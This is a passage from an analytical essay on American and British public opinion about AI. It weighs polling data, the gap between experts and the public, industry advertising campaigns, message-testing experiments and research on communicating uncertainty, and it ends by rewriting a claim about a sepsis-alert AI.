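Many also doubt that they will share in the gains. Dataconomy reported that in an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 64% of Americans doubted that AI's benefits would be widespread, and only 8% thought it very likely that everyone would benefit. They expected high earners and technology companies to gain and low-paid workers to lose, according to TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. When Quinnipiac asked respondents whether the people and organisations leading AI's development represented their interests, 5% said yes, 47% said no, and 46% said they didn't know enough to answer.

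People can believe that AI will bring benefits and still distrust the institutions that develop or regulate it. Pew found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same as in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 62% to 67%. Between the two surveys, which were conducted before and after Donald Trump's return to office, that share fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. This suggests that answers about government and AI partly reflect who is in power.

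Finally, people may accept that the benefits are real but think the harms are too great. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Anthropic's survey, 56% worried that people would come to depend on AI to think for them. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. One of them, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who uses AI to write assignments, said she worries about its effects on children (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

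Pollsters sometimes mistake a sensible preference for distrust. A Quinnipiac University poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone, and 81% wanted both. So 84% wanted AI involved, and most chose the arrangement that MASAI tested, in which a radiologist with AI support read every mammogram. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, nevertheless thought the responses reflected a lack of trust in AI.

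### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are much more optimistic. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among the authors and presenters at AI conferences. Stanford HAI compares the shares who expected AI to have a positive effect on each field over the next 20 years:

| Field | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
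| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts and the public agree on more than the size of the gaps suggests. Both are most hopeful about medicine, and neither expects AI to do much good for elections. The 50-point gap on jobs is about how people do their work. When Pew asked about the number of jobs instead, 39% of the experts expected fewer and only 19% expected more, while 64% of the public expected fewer.

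The experts' answers are also not necessarily correct. A machine-learning researcher probably knows better than a nurse what a scan-reading program can do, but not whether a short-staffed hospital will use it well. Many of these experts' careers also depend on AI's success.

In a newer comparison using answers from 2025, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that 83% of the public and 46% of practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative. 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners expected its future effect to be negative.

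Loakman and Lin surveyed only 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly Europeans, whom they reached through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer such a survey, and only 40% of Americans in Pew's representative survey expected AI's effect on society to be negative. The 83% figure is therefore probably much too high for the population as a whole. The finding that about half of the practitioners were pessimistic about the technology they work on is more useful, because it doesn't fit the idea that anyone who understands AI will welcome it.

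### Does using AI make people trust it?

More Americans are using AI, so distrust should be fading if it comes from unfamiliarity. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, though the question changed slightly. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025.

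Americans' trust in AI has stalled on one measure and fallen slightly on another. In Quinnipiac's poll, 21% thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier, while the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, still above its level in 2023 and 2024. Across the 19 countries in CARMA's study, trust rose from 26% to 30%.

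Yet people who use AI a lot worry less. In Anthropic's survey, 54% of those who used it at work every day feared job losses, compared with 70% of those who never did. Anthropic acknowledges that this may be because enthusiasts adopted AI first. Even if daily use does make people 16 percentage points less likely to worry, its growth could have had almost no visible effect on public opinion. NORC found that daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% in 2025, which would lower worry across the population by 0.08 × 16, or about 1.3 points. By comparison, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points in a year in Quinnipiac's polls.

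Young adults are the clearest exception to the idea that people trust AI more as they become familiar with it. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but in Gallup's surveys the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Many of them are looking for a first job, and 81% of the youngest generation in Quinnipiac's poll expected AI to reduce job opportunities, so using AI may not be what made them distrust it.

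Heavy users of AI are no less likely than others to want government oversight. Among Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% told Anthropic that the government should be involved in AI's development and regulation, compared with 71% of all respondents.

### Has the industry explained itself badly?

Poor communication may be one reason for the scepticism. People think companies exaggerate, and almost half of CARMA's respondents said they paid less attention to a message simply because it mentioned AI.

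But people have clearly heard the industry's most attractive promise, since curing disease is their top hope for AI. Worsening publicity doesn't explain much of the scepticism either. In the coverage Sanchis analysed, positive articles fell from 57% of the total in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026 and negative ones rose from 13% to 28%, while public trust rose slightly.

Some of the bad news, such as job cuts that companies attribute to AI, also describes real losses that better communication would not undo. About 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI mentioned layoffs.

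### Does the public know too little?

A second explanation is that people would be more favourable if they knew more. Loakman and Lin, for example, call for a better-informed public as well as for practitioners who listen more. Quinnipiac's results allow a rough test, because it asked people how much they felt they knew about AI:

| | A great deal | A good amount | Just some | Hardly anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
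| Very or somewhat excited | 44% | 44% | 37% | 12% |
| Very concerned | 50% | 39% | 35% | 31% |
| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 40% | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| Say AI's leaders don't represent their interests | 64% | 55% | 43% | 29% |

People who feel they know hardly anything about AI are the least hopeful about it, so ignorance may explain some of the lack of enthusiasm. But those who feel they know a great deal are the most likely to be very concerned, and they are more than twice as likely as those who feel they know hardly anything to say that AI's leaders don't represent them. Only about 200 people said they know a great deal, so the figures for that group could be off by roughly nine percentage points either way, but chance would not easily produce these two differences.

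People who feel knowledgeable about AI may not be, and people who worry about AI may read more about it. But other results point the same way. Gallup found that the share of Americans who considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70% in two years, but attitudes towards it did not improve. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than those who had not gone beyond high school.

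The public does seem to underestimate how fast AI is improving. Stanford HAI describes a project in which experts and members of the public made forecasts about AI. When the two groups disagreed about its capabilities, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Correcting that error could easily make people more worried, since most already think AI is developing too fast.

### Are people judging the risks reasonably?

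The third explanation is that people have considered what AI is likely to do for them and have good reason to hesitate. Quinnipiac's figures by household income fit this well. In households earning over $200,000 a year, 66% of people expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, and 52% expected the same in their own daily lives. In households earning under $50,000, the figures were 34% and 26%. Access to American health care often depends on money, so poorer people have good reason to doubt that they will get the benefits first.

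These groups differ in more than income. Better-paid people are more likely to have degrees and to use AI, and 62% of workers in the richest group used it in their jobs, compared with 11% in the poorest. But if people's views of AI depend on whether they gain from it, we would also expect those who use it at work to like it more, because it can make their work easier.

Public opinion also matches the evidence in some fields. People are most hopeful about medicine, where the best trials have found benefits. They are more pessimistic about education than the evidence justifies, with 64% expecting more harm than good. The Turkish trial supports their worry about chatbots that give pupils the answers, but supervised programmes and well-designed tutors have helped pupils learn.

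Some people form opinions about AI without weighing it carefully. Concern jumped in 2023, when only 18% of Americans had used ChatGPT, so most people were reacting to what they had heard. Republicans and Democrats changed their minds about government regulation when the administration changed. Although 70% of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, only 30% of workers are concerned about losing their own job to it. Both views could be right, because losses may fall on new entrants or a minority of workers, but people also tend to be gloomier about the country than about themselves.

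Even so, this explanation fits the data best. It explains why people can like the tools, hope for cures and still want AI to slow down, and why the best-informed people are not the least worried. Ignorance probably explains some of the indifference among people who know little about AI, and exaggeration probably explains some of the distrust of companies.

### Whom do people trust to talk about AI?

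In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, the lowest figure for any institution. About 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. Anthropic is itself an AI company, so it has no obvious reason to invent a result unfavourable to AI companies.

Many people also distrust individual AI leaders. Lahiri reports that when CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent people in AI to act responsibly, a majority distrusted each one. Distrust ranged from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of the data company Palantir, with Amodei at around 75%. Generation Lab specialises in surveying young people, so older adults may be less distrustful.

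The people who speak most about AI's benefits are among those the public trusts least. Sanchis compared 6,006 articles from 500 news outlets with a survey of 6,300 people. Chief executives made up 30% of the commentators quoted on AI, and other senior executives another 25%. Coverage featuring chief executives was the most positive, but they were among the least trusted sources. Academics, who were more critical, were the most trusted but made up only 14% of the commentators. Almost half of respondents trusted journalists, whose coverage was the most negative.

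Sanchis concludes that people value expertise and independence more than optimism. That is plausible, but people may also trust academics for reasons unrelated to AI, and CARMA sells companies advice on their reputations. Companies could draw the wrong lesson and hire professors to make the same promises. Many academics who study AI already take money from the industry, and people who say in a survey that they trust "independent experts" may trust a particular one less once they learn who paid for the research.

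## Does telling people about AI's benefits change their minds?

AI companies and their political allies have spent heavily to win over this sceptical public. TechNet, an association of technology executives, ran an early campaign, described in its *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. The advertisements said that AI was improving lives, growing the economy and keeping people safe.

The largest sums since then have come from political groups. Build American AI, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors, is an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, a political committee that can raise unlimited money. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the super PAC had raised at least $50 million from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Its leaders promised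 to "aggressively highlight the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities", according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

Much of the advertising was about policy instead. In November 2025 the group began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was planning to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* described a separate $100 million campaign for President Trump's AI agenda, started by former White House official Taylor Budowich.

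Some of the AI industry's political advertisements promoted candidates. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

Companies' advertisements have been vaguer. In July 2026 Meta released a video that showed concerts, snowboarding and laughing children, with the message that "the future is for everyone". *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Mara Einstein, who studies media at Queens College in New York, said the video didn't address how AI would affect the viewer. *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic's July commercial included the phrase "hope in hard questions".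 A few weeks later, in the post that Willison excerpts, Amodei wrote that "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would not win back trust.

It is hard to know what any of this achieved. Build American AI says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as supporters, but Transformer found that the organisation had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking people to sign up. People who give their details to help America "beat China" may already have favoured AI. Political advertising generally has small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 American presidential campaign advertisements in experiments and reported in *Science Advances* in 2020 that the advertisements moved voting intentions by less than one percentage point on average. Opinions about AI are probably less fixed than opinions about presidential candidates, so advertisements could move them further.

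### Sixty-five pieces of good news

The most encouraging result for the industry comes from the American polling company Morning Consult, which showed 1,522 adults 65 real examples of AI doing good on 15 and 16 September 2026. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%.

Scribner describes no control group that read 65 items about something else, so the poll is only a before-and-after comparison. People who answer the same question twice in one survey can usually guess what the pollster hopes to find, especially after reading 65 pieces of good news and no bad news, and some will give a warmer second answer to be agreeable. The poll is also weak evidence about ordinary life, where hardly anyone reads 65 success stories in a row.

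The poll also asked whether each example made people trust AI more. These were the five most successful:

| Example, as the poll presented it | Said they trusted AI more | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A Veterans Affairs tool flagged over 130,000 at-risk veterans and helped connect them to care | 56% | A comparison with similar veterans found fewer recorded suicide attempts but no significant change in deaths |
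| A system flagged suspicious transactions before any money left an account | 56% | An anecdote, with no figures or comparison |
| A Mayo Clinic tool spotted pancreatic cancer up to three years before diagnosis | 55% | Tests on stored scans, with no evidence that patients lived longer |
| GraphCast, a weather model, showed how early warnings of disasters are possible | 55% | Accurate forecasts, checked against real weather, but no measurement of lives saved |
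| A Johns Hopkins system cut sepsis deaths by about 20% | 54% | A comparison of fast and slow responses to the alert, in which every patient had the AI |

The percentages that Scribner calls a "trust bump" are the shares of people who said their trust had grown. Readers could mistake the 56% figure for a 56-point rise in trust. Like users' estimates of the time they save, these percentages depend on people judging a change in themselves.

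Examples with stronger evidence don't seem to be more persuasive. The fraud anecdote scored as well as GraphCast, an earlier weather model from the company whose forecasts now beat the official ones on many storms. However, this compares only the top five of 65 examples, and their scores are within two points of one another, which is less than the poll's margin of error. A proper check would grade the evidence for all 65 and test whether the better-supported ones persuaded more people.

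All five also appear to be predictive AI, so they give people no reason to trust a chatbot more.

Morning Consult sells research on how people see brands, and its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calls consumer distrust a growing threat to the AI industry, so the company has a reason to look for messages that reduce that distrust. The report also says Americans are souring on AI even as they recognise its practical benefits, which suggests that good examples have not been enough to win people over outside the survey.

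### A British test with a control group

A better test comes from *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communications. The polling company FocalData surveyed 2,004 British adults for it in February 2026. A computer assigned about a sixth of them to a control group, which read nothing. Everyone else read one of five arguments for AI, each 126 to 144 words long. Both groups then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK. The intervals below are calculated from the counts Teneo published.

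| Argument | Support | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 48% | 3 (−5 to 10) |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% | 0 (−7 to 8) |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 56% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% | 7 (−1 to 15) |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45% | 0 (−8 to 8) |

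The public services argument very probably did raise support. The result would pass a significance threshold five times stricter than usual, which allows for the fact that five arguments were tested. Politeness doesn't explain the result well either, because people who read the safety argument had just as much reason to be polite and were no more supportive than the control group.

Teneo overstates its findings when it says that only one argument changed minds. Support was less than four points higher with the public services argument than with the everyday life one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy.uk's news article *AI roll out could stall as public opinion remains divided* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It reports 52% support with the everyday life argument beside 56% with the public services one, as if both had changed minds, but the 52% is not significantly higher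 than the control group's 45%.

About 63% of the people who read the safety argument found it believable, almost the same as the 64% for the public services argument, but the safety argument had no measurable effect on support. What people say about a message is therefore a poor guide to how it affects their opinions. This is a reason to doubt Morning Consult's ranking, which relies entirely on what people said.

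The winning argument in Britain is that AI will speed up diagnosis, help manage waiting lists and let nurses and police officers spend more time on skilled work. It includes no figures and cites no studies. When Teneo asked people why they liked it, the most common answer, given by 27%, was shorter NHS waiting times. None of the British trials of Copilot measured waiting times, so they provide no evidence for that benefit. Teneo says the argument depends on how AI performs in practice in the health service.

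Teneo also has an interest in the result, because it sells the kind of research it recommends. It found that technology professionals picked the winning argument 21% of the time, when guessing would give 20%, and concluded that companies need research instead of instinct. The finding may still be right, and Teneo published its full texts and counts. Publishers of most message tests disclose less.

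### How long does persuasion last?

Neither poll re-interviewed people later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gives the best indication of what they would have found. In its large experiments, people talked to a chatbot about a British political issue or read a message it had written about one. A month after the conversations, roughly 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained. If Teneo's 10 points faded at the same rate, about four would remain after a month. The effect of a short text may fade faster than that of a conversation, and people would also have heard arguments against AI during that month.

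Other academic work suggests that the word "AI" can itself put people off. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,850 people in Germany judged tasks in public discussions, such as moderating a debate, after being told at random that either a human or an AI would do each task. People expected worse discussions when the AI did it and were less willing to take part. The effect was smaller among people who already saw benefits in AI. That doesn't prove that telling others about the benefits would help, because the experiment didn't try to change anyone's view of AI.

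Surveys also leave cause and effect unclear. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a national survey in China, found that people who saw clear benefits in AI tended to accept it even if they also saw risks, but people may see benefits in AI because they already like it. Cheung and Ho (2026) surveyed 1,002 people in Singapore for *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*. Support for the drones was not directly linked to knowledge about AI, but it was linked to believing that scientists and the authorities were credible. If that link is causal, who makes a claim may matter more than how many facts it contains.

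### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Communicators often leave out confidence intervals because they fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether this fear is justified. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read an estimate, such as that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in Britain. One group saw only the estimate. A second also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

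On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.5 when no uncertainty was mentioned, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The small drop with the range could be due to chance. In three more experiments and a test on the BBC News website, ranges also had at most a minor effect on trust.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the Covid-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Everyone read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range from 10% to 34%. The range made people trust the number slightly less but didn't change their trust in those who produced it, while a vague warning lowered trust in both. The review *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) likewise recommends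 using numbers rather than words to express uncertainty.

These results are good news for anyone who wants to report AI's benefits honestly, but they don't cover the hardest cases. Even the lowest figure in Kerr's range meant that many older people needed a hospital bed, but MASAI's range for interval cancers includes the possibility that AI increased them. Readers who see that range may well, and should, lose confidence in the claim that AI reduced these cancers.

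Kerr and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the evidence behind it. Many claims about AI have the second kind. For example, readers could not learn from an interval around the NHS's 43 minutes that the figure came from hand-picked case studies, so they need that stated in words.

### Inform or persuade?

In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Blastland and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the unemployment experiment, argued that people who communicate evidence should aim to inform, not persuade. They recommended disclosing uncertainty, stating how good the evidence is and presenting harms alongside benefits.

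The case for this approach is that patients, hospitals and voters have to choose between particular tools, so they need information that leads them to trust tools that work and doubt tools that don't. A persuasive message succeeds if it raises support, whether or not the tool works. Knowing about AI's mistakes also helps people use it well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which such warnings made people less likely to pick up an AI system's biases.

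A serious counterargument is that critics of AI tell vivid stories about lost jobs and dead children, so a company that answers with statistics may lose the argument even when it is right. People could then miss real benefits. A farmer who distrusts an accurate monsoon forecast will plant the wrong amount, and a woman who skips her mammogram because AI will help read it loses the benefit of screening.

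Some evidence supports this worry. A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues found that people find a treatment more attractive when told that it cuts risk by a fifth than when given the same effect in absolute numbers. Van der Bles and colleagues quote researchers who think that the drive for more openness about scientific uncertainty "does more harm than good". Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which adding a range to a prediction of Covid-19 deaths lowered people's trust in scientists. Teneo argues from its own results that a purely defensive approach is unlikely to shift opinion.

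But the safety argument in Teneo's test was a promise that rules would manage the risks, not a cautious account of evidence, and it included no results. The conversation experiments suggest that facts can be persuasive, since giving people plenty of information was the most effective of the eight strategies tested. They also show the danger of aiming for persuasion, because the methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

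A vivid claim can also be accurate. It is honest to tell the story of the boy in Nairobi whose heart defect was found after a yellow alert, along with the trial that found no clear benefit to patients overall. Accurate press releases also got into the news about as often as exaggerated ones. The direct test would be to show people a precise claim about AI and an exaggerated version of it, then measure their support and understanding some weeks later. Neither Teneo nor Morning Consult ran this test.

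On balance, companies have more to gain from informing people than they seem to think, though they will still lose some support, mainly for tools with weak evidence.

### Rewriting the sepsis claim

An honest version of the claim "AI cut sepsis deaths by about 20%" would also include what the researchers compared, how many people died, how uncertain the result is and who did the study.

The published figures supply most of what is missing. Adams and colleagues estimated that a quick response to the alert went with a 18.7% lower risk of death (interval 9.4 to 27.0%), or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients (1.7 to 5.1). If 3.3 is 18.7% of the death rate among the other patients, that rate was 3.3 / 0.187, or about 17.6 per 100. Subtracting 3.3 gives about 14.3 per 100 for patients whose clinicians responded quickly. A fuller claim could read:

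> Five American hospitals used an AI system that warns staff about sepsis. After adjusting for how ill patients were, about 143 in every 1,000 died when a clinician confirmed the warning within three hours, compared with about 176 in every 1,000 when the clinician did not. That is a difference of 33 deaths per 1,000, with a plausible range of 17 to 51. The system monitored every patient, so the study can't show how many deaths the system prevented. The Johns Hopkins team that developed the system ran the study, and the university and some of the researchers could earn money from sales.

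This is about 100 words long, shorter than any of the messages in Teneo's test. The range alone would not have been enough, because all of it is well above zero. A reader who saw only "20%, with a range from 9 to 27%" would feel surer that the AI had saved lives, even though the study compared two groups that both had the AI.

A headline or 30-second advertisement has no room for 100 words. The most important change is to replace "cut", which implies that the AI caused the difference. "Sepsis patients were less likely to die when clinicians responded quickly to an AI warning" is accurate and fits in a headline. It is also less impressive, since most people already assume that a quick response helps. A company that wants to say AI saves lives would do better to cite the heart alert in Taiwan, which reduced deaths in a randomised trial.
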